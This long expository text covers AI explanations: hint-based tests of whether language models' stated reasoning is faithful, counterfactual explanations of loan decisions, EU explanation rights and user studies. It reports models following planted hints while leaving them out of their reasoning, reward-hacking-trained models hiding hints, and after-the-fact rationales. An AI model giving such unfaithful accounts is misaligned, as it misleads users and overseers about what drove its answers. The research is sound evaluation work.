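To find out whether a model's stated reasoning leaves something out, a researcher has to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, and the simplest way is to add that influence to the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues in 2023, who added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their stated reasoning did not mention it.

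Young's version of the test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher counts the hint as an influence only if the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
4. For those answers, the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

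The result is a rate:

Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all influenced answers

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them, the rate of mention is 25%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported this rate for their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason before they answer. They also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

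Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Overall, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the answers that the hint influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates. It also varied widely with the kind of hint: it was 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen an option in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

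DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test defined a mention more broadly. Each rate therefore applies to a model in one particular test and is hard to compare across studies.

Even for the same answers, the measured rate of mentions depends on what counts as a mention. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%, accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. For the hints about a professor, the first procedure gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. A model might write, "The professor says C, but I will work it out myself," and then argue for C. The phrase search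 would count this as a mention, but a judge could reasonably decide that the reasoning conceals how much the hint mattered.

Most users read only the final answer. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompts only told the models to select an option, and a model that answers "C" leaves out all its reasons, so Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress the information goes too far. But a user who sees only that answer still learns nothing about the hint.

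In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. Their hint stated that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Claude mentioned the hint much more often than the others but followed it about as often. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. Biases can fade from one generation of models to the next. When Afolabi and colleagues put the right answer in the same position in every example, as in the 2023 research, doing so had almost no effect.

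### What these tests can and cannot show

If a hint changes a model's answer and the model's reasoning does not mention the hint, the reasoning is incomplete. Reasoning that does mention the hint can still include false reasons. The tests also provide little evidence of how often models leave out ordinary influences that nobody planted. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a result for one kind of influence may not apply to another.

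A test that counts only changed answers also misses weaker influences. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how hints from a professor, a friend or a dog changed the probability of each answer in three families of open models. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by a roughly constant factor. With a factor of 4, for example, an answer with a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 50% (4 to 4), while one with a 5% chance (1 to 19) rises to about 17% (4 to 19). In the 5% case, the model will probably still give its original answer, and Young's test would record no influence.

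The effect persisted even when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source. One small model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition," an explanation that may well be faithful but is not plausible.

Chance can distort the results too. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and that even removing a comma can change its answer. Suppose 40 answers change to the hinted option, but 4 would have changed to it in a second run without the hint. Faithful reasoning for those 4 would not mention the hint, so the test would wrongly count them as failures.

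The results of removing a stated reason can be just as hard to interpret. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers treat this as likely but not definitive evidence that the models had added the reasons after reaching their answers.

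The loan formula shows why such evidence is not definitive. If the applicant had missed two payments, the score would be 8 − 6 − 2 = 0. Removing either missed payment raises it to 3, which is still a refusal, so someone who checked only the decision would think that neither mattered. Removing both raises the score to 6, which is an approval. Similarly, if a patient has four signs of a disease, a model may give the same diagnosis with one of them blanked out. It helps to check scores or probabilities as well as decisions, and to remove several reasons together.

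### How much falsehood an explanation may contain

Philosophers disagree about whether an account that is not strictly true can still explain anything.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez starts from the traditional view that an explanation must be true, since otherwise the ancient theory that the planets circle the Earth would count as an explanation of their movements. He argues that people usually cannot give a true explanation of a single decision by an opaque network, partly because these networks involve chance. He therefore proposes aiming for understanding instead, which surrogate models can provide without being strictly true.

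Páez was too pessimistic about single decisions. Chance may affect which weights training produces, but the bank can still run the trained network on an edited application. If removing the missed payment reliably turns the refusal into an approval, then "We would have approved you without the missed payment" is true, although it leaves out nearly everything about the network.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also thinks that false models can provide understanding, but still calls the result an explanation. He argues against what he calls the rationalization objection. Critics say that LIME only rationalises a network's decision, because the simple formula it fits to the network's outputs works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers.

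Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealizations, which deliberately misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it correctly relates a gas's pressure to its temperature under ordinary conditions.

This is a good defence of some simplifications. Suppose the bank's new network takes off 3 points for a missed payment if someone earns about €40,000, but only 2 if they earn €80,000. "A missed payment takes off 3 points" is a useful idealization for the applicant, and the bank can say at what incomes it stops being accurate. The sentence about the job change is not an idealization, because the score does not depend on the job.

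Boris Babic of the University of Toronto objects that many different after-the-fact rationales can fit the same decision. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports his example from a 2022 conference. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk's account fits the decision, but so would many others. Babic thinks LIME has the same problem, and adds that its explanations can change when new data arrive.

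Fleisher's argument does not settle this, because it does not show which of several false models to use. Suppose everyone the bank refused last month had missed a payment and recently changed jobs, and everyone it approved had done neither. Either fact alone would then explain every decision. Changing one fact at a time in an application and rerunning the model can show which affects the decision, just as a hearing with the prisoner in a blue shirt could test the clerk's account. LIME runs the model on altered inputs, so its explanations rest on better evidence than the clerk's. Babic's objection is strongest against explanations checked only on past decisions.

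Babic would rather build trust through testing and regulation, as with medicines, which patients take without knowing how they work. That could reassure an applicant that the bank's system is reliable, but it would not tell them why they were refused.

### When the user would accept a false account

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026; first published in 2018) takes the more permissive view that a convincing explanation is sometimes better than the true one. It suggests that a service robot that has surprised its user may give the reason the user is more likely to understand or accept, as long as that reason fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. The paper does not extend this to accident investigations or legal compliance, where people need the true reason.

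A false explanation can cause trouble even when it seems harmless. Suppose a delivery robot takes the long way around a building because its map wrongly shows a locked door, but tells the user it is avoiding a crowd. The user accepts this and never corrects the map, so the robot keeps taking the long way. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that users may be unable to tell a rationale from the true reason. A user could therefore rely on a rationale for something important without knowing that it was only meant to satisfy them.

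Meske and colleagues propose a stricter rule. An explanation may leave out calculations and minor factors. It may also describe the decision roughly, if it keeps what mattered and makes clear that it is an approximation. But giving reasons that the decision model does not support is "never acceptable". More serious decisions allow less simplification and call for stricter checks.

They also separate faithfulness from factual truth and from agreement with professional knowledge. Suppose people who have just changed jobs repay less often, and experienced lenders know this. The chatbot's letter would then rest on a true fact and sound lending practice, but it would still give the wrong reason for this refusal.

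The rule against unsupported reasons suits the bank better than Sheh and Monteath's exception. It allows "A missed payment takes off about 3 points at your income" and rules out giving the job change as a reason. But a letter containing only true statements can still mislead, for example by mentioning the debt but not the missed payment. Meske and colleagues let experts and the organisation using the system decide which factors an explanation must always include. A bank may prefer to leave out the awkward ones, so someone outside the lending team should have a say in that decision.

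### Checks without access to the model's internals

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it carefully. Afolabi and colleagues asked ten lay people and five physicians to rate three models' replies to patients' questions. The lay people rated all three about equally well, while the physicians saw clear differences. But the physicians could judge only whether a reply was medically sound, because the text did not show how the model had produced it. Tools that read a model's internal activity, such as natural language autoencoders, require access to the model's internals that most people do not have, and their output can also contain made-up details.

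If the bank still uses its formula, the easiest check is to compare every reason in the letter with the formula's three terms before sending it. This would have caught the job change. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard whenever a language model turns technical results into prose, because the model may add causes the results do not contain.

A system without labelled terms needs experiments. Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a language model that reads the whole application, including a loan officer's note that says "I would refuse this one." The model refuses the loan and gives the job change as its reason. An employee then runs several versions of the application 20 times each, starting a new conversation every time:

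| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Same facts in different words | 17 |
| Five years in the same job | 18 |
| No missed payment | 3 |
| No note from the loan officer | 7 |

The reworded version shows how much the result varies when nothing relevant has changed. Five years in the same job made no more difference than the rewording did, so the model's stated reason fails the test. The missed payment and the officer's note both made a large difference, but the explanation mentioned neither. An officer who wants an independent opinion would do better to leave their own out of the prompt.

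The edited applications should look like real ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may refuse to answer if the text looks unnatural, or rely on what it learned in training if information is missing. Changing the job's start date is therefore a better test than deleting it.

Anyone who can question a model can check its explanations by asking for the same comparison in both directions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The highest rate for any model was 13%, but the rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. A loan officer could ask whether one applicant is a safer borrower than another, then ask the reverse in a separate conversation. If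 the model says yes both times, at least one of its arguments is wrong. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model can give the same false reason every time. A faithful reason should also help people predict the model's other decisions, and checking this requires tests with users.

The refused applicant usually cannot run any of these experiments, but can ask the bank, "What would my score have been if I had not changed jobs?" Someone at the bank should then remove the job change from the application and run it through the scoring system again. If they only pass the question to the chatbot that wrote the letter, it may make up a number that fits the explanation in the letter.

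## Explaining a decision to someone who must act on it or contest it

An applicant who asks what their score would have been without the job change is checking a reason the bank has already given. The bank could also run such comparisons before it writes to the applicant, and include the useful ones. Applicants who want to get the loan next time need different information from those who want to show that the refusal was a mistake.

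*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations should give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions. In its example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. The person can use this explanation without knowing how the model works, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its model.

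### Finding the nearest approval

Countless changes would have turned the loan refusal into an approval, including an income of €1 million. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one. They search for an altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the two applications. The first term is zero when the altered application gets exactly the score it needs, and the second grows as the two applications differ more. The number λ sets how much missing that score counts. In practice, the researchers solve for x′, then repeatedly increase λ and solve again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

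Suppose the bank varies only the applicant's income and measures distance in units of €10,000. With λ = 1, the best compromise is an income of €43,750, which scores 3.75, so the bank would still refuse the applicant. With λ = 10, it is €44,875, which scores 3.975. Larger values of λ bring this income closer to €45,000, which scores 9 − 3 − 2 = 4.

To compare changes in different inputs, the method needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

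d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

To calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD) for income, the bank finds the median income, works out how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A change therefore counts as small if applicants commonly differ by that much.

If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is €10,000 for both income and debt, earning €5,000 more is a distance of 0.5 and owing €10,000 less is a distance of 1, so the pay rise is the nearest change that leads to approval. If debts vary more and their MAD is €25,000, owing €10,000 less is a distance of only 0.4 and becomes the nearest change for the same applicant under the same formula. If more than half of applicants have missed no payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the bank needs another scale for that input because it can't divide by zero.

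Wachter and colleagues also tried adding up squared differences, which favours small changes to everything at once. With income and debt in units of €10,000, the loan applicant would get the advice to earn about €1,430 more, owe about €710 less and have missed 0.79 payments. They got similarly impossible values from a network that predicted law students' grades. The network coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so they then allowed only 0 and 1. Adding up plain differences, as in the formula above, tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to explain.

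### Which change to tell the applicant

Researchers use the word "recourse" for a person's ability to get a different decision by changing their own circumstances. The applicant has at least three ways to do so:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income rises to €45,000 | 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 |
| Debt falls to €10,000 | 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 |
| Ten months pass and nothing else changes | 8 − 0 − 2 = 6 |

The smallest change that would have altered a decision may be useless to the person who receives the explanation. A nurse on a fixed pay scale can't simply earn €5,000 more, but might have €10,000 in savings to pay off debt. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend giving several diverse counterfactuals. Which ones are relevant depends partly on what the person can change. Starting the search from different random points can produce such a set.

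Waiting costs the applicant nothing and leaves the widest margin above the pass mark. If the bank raises that mark to 5 next year, an applicant who waits the ten months will score 6 and pass, while one who gets the pay rise and reapplies sooner will score 4 and fail again. But an applicant who needs the money next month can't wait, so the bank should list all three options.

A search for the nearest approval would find the third option only if someone added the 24-month rule. Without that rule, the search would return a requirement of zero missed payments, which the applicant can't meet because they can't undo a missed payment.

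A counterfactual also assumes everything else stays the same, which is often unrealistic. If the applicant takes a better-paid job but borrows €5,000 for a car to get there, the score is 9 − 3 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the bank refuses again. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating linked changes together, such as a new income and a new career. The bank could at least state that its figures hold only if the other inputs and its lending rules don't change.

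Neural networks can produce much stranger results. People who try to fool image classifiers use nearly the same search, and they have found that changes almost invisible to a person can give a picture a different label. If the bank's network reads bank statements, the nearest approval might be the same statement with one payment three cents larger. This would be a true counterfactual, but the applicant could learn nothing useful from it, and the bank should take it as a sign that its network is unreliable. Wachter and colleagues therefore stress that the altered case must be possible as well as near.

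### What a counterfactual can leave out

"We would have approved you with an income of €45,000" is true, but it can leave a rejected applicant more confused if their colleague got a loan while earning only €35,000. The explanation omits the applicant's missed payment, which accounts for the difference.

The omission matters even more if the bank has made a mistake. Suppose the applicant paid on time but the bank recorded the payment as missed. The correct score is 6, so the applicant should have been given the loan. An applicant who is told only about income won't know to look for the receipt, and may spend a year trying to earn more.

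A counterfactual shows only some of the things a decision depends on. In the experiment with law students, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have affected a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because the search may have found a smaller change to another input that was enough to alter the decision. They think large statistical studies are better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

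A counterfactual also doesn't justify the 3-point deduction. The lack of justification may not matter to someone who only wants the loan, but it does to someone who wants to challenge the rule.

### A test with loan decisions

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested counterfactuals with 288 people who decided whether to approve other people's loan applications. Some participants worked alone, and some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and its general accuracy. The rest saw this information plus one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations showed three altered versions of the application with the changed values highlighted. Participants practised on eight applications and then judged eight more, three of which the AI got wrong.

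When asked how far they agreed that the explanation was easy to understand, people gave the counterfactuals lower ratings than a chart of attributions. Nobody tested whether they could predict the AI's decisions or say what an applicant should change.

The counterfactuals may still have improved their decisions. In the main analysis, people who saw them were more accurate, but the difference was not significant at the strict threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set in advance (p = 0.015). The improvement was significant in a further analysis that took account of whether the AI was right. Participants also found the task easier with counterfactuals when the AI was right. The researchers had not planned this analysis as a test of their hypotheses, so another study would have to confirm its results.

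The participants were doing a loan officer's job, and most had little experience of it. They had to compare the original application with three altered versions, each with eleven attributes. An applicant who reads "You would have needed €10,000 less debt" has a much easier task and a strong reason to pay attention. The study is therefore a weak reason for a bank to withhold counterfactuals from applicants, though it is a good reason to test the wording on them.

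### Something stable to check and change

A bank could avoid choosing among counterfactuals by letting applicants explore for themselves. Pafla and colleagues, who doubt that looking inside a model helps everyday users, think a system is explainable to its users only if it gives them something stable that they can inspect, change and hold to account. They illustrate this with an invented clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic uses a score:

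Score = 1 × abnormal ECG + 1 × raised troponin + 0.5 × over 65 − 1 × clear non-cardiac cause

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Each item counts as 1 if true and 0 if not, and a patient who scores 2 or more sees the specialist. Suppose a nurse enters a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG, whose troponin result has not arrived. The score is 1 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, which is too low. When the result comes back raised, the nurse changes that entry and the score rises to 2.5. If a doctor asks why, the nurse can answer, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated." Anyone can check this by changing the troponin entry back, which returns the score to 1.5.

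The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives reasons that sound medical. The doctor asks what it would recommend if the troponin result were normal and nothing else changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards the specialist. Its recommendation changes when staff enter new information, but they can't tell how much any single fact counts.

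Pafla and colleagues wrote the chatbot's lines themselves, so the case illustrates their criterion but is not evidence of how real chatbots behave. Staff could also re-enter the case with a normal troponin result and see what the chatbot recommends, as the bank did when it changed the job's start date. But they would have to do this several times, and the result might not hold for the next patient, whereas one sum with the score gives an answer that holds for every patient.

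A score can meet the criterion and still be medically unsound, but it is easier to criticise. For example, a specialist who thinks half a point for age is too little can say which number should change.

The bank's formula meets the criterion if applicants can use it. A web page where they enter an income, a debt and the date of a missed payment, and see the resulting score, would let them find any counterfactual they want, including ones the bank would never have thought to send. Even two counterfactuals reveal a good deal about the formula, which weakens the objection the bank might make that the page reveals it. Anyone who learns that €5,000 more income or €10,000 less debt would have been enough can work out that the bank gives each euro of income twice the weight of a euro of debt.

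### When a list of reasons is not enough

In another case from Pafla and colleagues, people need to know what to do next. Patients at a clinic are waiting with numbered tickets. The screen calls 7 and 9, then jumps to 31, 27 and 44. People start to argue and crowd around the desk. An AI assistant displays a message that it has applied a "triage override", with reasons such as stronger symptoms and higher risk, but the arguing continues.

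A senior clerk then tells the room that there has been a bus accident and that the next two calls will also be emergencies, after which the clinic will return to ticket order. The clerk adds that a banner on the screen will show when an emergency takes priority and which number comes next, and that anyone who feels worse should come to the desk. Number 10 comes up on the screen, and people sit down again.

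The assistant's reasons may all have been true, but they left out how long the exception would last, whether patients' tickets still counted and how patients could check. The clerk's announcement covered all three without describing how the assistant ranks patients.

Pafla and colleagues raise an objection to their own case: an assistant with more context, such as a video feed of the waiting room and news of the accident, could also have announced the cause and calmed everyone down. They accept that the right context can help, but only if it lets the system take part in the situation as the clerk does, by responding to what happens next and answering for the consequences. In their view, giving a chatbot more text only improves its imitation of what such a person would say.

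Their reply is convincing about promises. The clerk's announcement worked because the screen then called number 10. If it had called 52, the same words would have made things worse. But an AI assistant could do much of what the clerk did if it controlled the screen, kept to the announced order and passed complaints to someone with authority. Pafla and colleagues leave room for such systems, so their argument counts mainly against chatbots whose statements don't commit anyone to act.

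If a bank tells an applicant "Your missed payment will stop counting in ten months", the applicant may turn down another lender, relying on the bank to keep its rule. The bank should either promise to apply the same rule when the applicant returns or warn them that it may change.

The clerk's explanation would not help a patient who thinks the clinic underestimated their symptoms. This patient needs to know what the clinic recorded about them and how it compares cases, which is closer to what the assistant's list showed. The list failed because it was shown to people who mainly wanted to know whether to keep waiting.

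### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does contain one.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached this result. It told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

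The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. Its main purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

According to the judgment, the organisation has to explain the decision in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation has to give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

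The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. A single counterfactual about income would be risky for the bank, because the applicant would not learn that the bank had also used the missed payment. The words "actually applied" rule out the chatbot's letter about the job change, however clear it was.

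The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that an organisation that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. National law can't require that trade secrets always take priority.

A letter that complies with the judgment could be short. The bank might write: "We approve applications that score 4 or more, and yours scored 3. We used your income of €40,000, one payment missed 14 months ago and your debts of €20,000. You would have scored 4 with an income of €45,000 or with debts of €10,000. If nothing else changes, you will score 6 in ten months, when the missed payment stops counting. If any of these figures is wrong, send us proof and we will calculate your score again." The bank can add its formula, since three terms with a sentence of explanation are simpler than the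 complex mathematics the Court had in mind.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Many lenders have a loan officer make the final decision with the help of an AI's score. The GDPR right may not cover these cases, but a right in the EU's AI Act can. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, this right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

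Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. This probably covers the bank's neural network. It may not cover the original formula, because people chose its weights by hand, so it may not count as an AI system.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

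However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no Annex III system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any of them. A bank can avoid this dispute by giving the explanation now.

The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR right. The overlap is smaller when a loan officer plays a real part in the decision.

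### Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

The letter above gives the applicant the facts the bank used and what would have changed the result, but no justification for the 3-point deduction. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to both kinds of information. The right protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them and to pursue those interests within an institution.

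Being able to act on a decision or contest it matters most when an institution has power over people and they can't easily avoid it. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know the bank's rules before applying, to plan, and needs to know afterwards how the bank applied them, to spot a mistake. To argue that a rule is unfair, the applicant also needs to know what is supposed to justify it. Vredenburgh accepts that explanations burden institutions, but thinks the burden is tolerable given what the explanations protect.

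Elanor Taylor is sceptical of such a right in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), arguing that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, or even impossible, to get from automated systems. Taylor would instead judge these systems by their outcomes. For a bank, this could mean checking whether its decisions are accurate and whether they treat some groups worse than others.

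Taylor's objection is stronger against a demand for the network's own reasons than against the letter above. The bank can find out what would have changed a decision by running the model again, and it can ask its staff to defend the rule. If nobody at the bank can defend what the network does, the applicant has good reason to complain.

Checking outcomes would reveal problems that no single letter could, such as a deduction that falls mainly on people whose employers pay late. But it would probably miss a payment the bank recorded wrongly, because one error barely changes the averages. The applicant with the receipt could spot that error as soon as they read which facts the bank had used.

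## Testing whether the explanation worked

An applicant with a receipt can use the bank's letter to prove a recording error, but only if they read the letter and understand it. The bank can't find out whether they do by rereading its own draft. It has to give the letter to people and see what happens, and it can measure at least four things:

| What the test measures | What the bank could ask the applicant |
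|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied are you with this explanation? |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand why we refused your application? |
| Prediction of the model's behaviour | Would we approve you if you had missed the payment 30 months ago? |
| Quality of decisions | Here are your payment records. Is our decision correct, and what will you do next? |

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, an applicant may be satisfied with a warmly worded letter but still not know when to reapply. Another may be able to predict every score and think the formula is outrageous.

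### Why ratings can mislead

Satisfaction and felt understanding are the easiest to measure, because the bank only needs a questionnaire. But people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people think they know how bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. The paper also cites a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which people felt they understood an AI after reading its explanations but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

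Language models write fluently, which may strengthen the illusion of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), users rated their understanding of an AI higher when a language model explained charts of its decisions to them. Their trust also rose, especially among those whose self-rated understanding rose most. These are all self-ratings, so they don't show that anyone understood the AI better.

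In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with performance. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, and highlighted the part of each line that supposedly decided the class. One group saw fully correct highlighting. For the other three groups, the highlighting overlapped with the correct part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised guessing the AI's answers on 20 graphs, seeing its answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

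People's ratings matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result should worry a bank that relies on questionnaires, because ratings would be least informative when an explanation is faulty.

People can also give poor ratings to tools that help them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which tools that made people stop and think reduced overreliance but were rated worse. Ratings are still useful for finding letters that applicants consider rude or unreadable.

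### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers call the task in Baer's experiment forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's answers to new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the model's answer to one input and then predicts its answer to a changed version. For example, the bank could ask the person whether the applicant would still have been refused with €10,000 less debt. Both tasks measure simulatability, how well a person can predict the model's outputs after seeing its explanations.

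People can often guess correctly without any explanation, so researchers calculate a gain:

Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose people see ten altered loan applications and predict the bank's decision on each. Without the bank's letter, they predict 6 correctly, because most people know that debt counts against a borrower. With the letter, they predict 9 correctly. The letter therefore improves their accuracy by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the bank reported only the 0.9, it would be crediting the letter with predictions people could already make without it.

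A true explanation doesn't always lead to good predictions. Baer and colleagues found that participants predicted more accurately when the highlighting was fully correct than when it was 70% or 55% correct, but even fully correct highlighting helped only some of them do much better than chance. People can also predict well without understanding the AI. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Similarly, the applicant who thought one missed payment rules a person out for good would have predicted this refusal correctly.

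### How much a model's own explanation helps

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested self-explanations by having three language models answer questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying them afterwards. A person or another language model then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it.

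| Judge | Mean gain from step-by-step reasoning | Mean gain from a justification written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| Stronger language model | 0.149 | 0.156 |

The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without explanations. The weaker judge's gains probably overstate how much it learned. Judges could apparently decline to guess, and on one type of question the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time before it saw an explanation, worse than chance. Some of its gain may come from guessing more often.

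The 28 participants had to guess every time, and only about GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance or to thinking about the same question twice. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so a questionnaire would have made the explanations look very successful.

The participants' notes show that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and remained unsure when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not covered. Sometimes a plausible detail misled people who had been right without it. One participant, for example, took a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs as a sign of how the model would answer about police officers. These findings are another reason for the bank to state its 24-month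 rule instead of only naming the missed payment.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real data. In one task, the models judged whether patients had heart disease, and the two patients in a pair differed in one or two facts. Five language models, at least three of them also among the 18, made the predictions. The researchers divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

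Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the loan example, the normalised gain is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75, so the letter removed three quarters of the errors. For the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%.

A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from the answer. The result complements the hint tests of stated reasoning, which show what explanations leave out.

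But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

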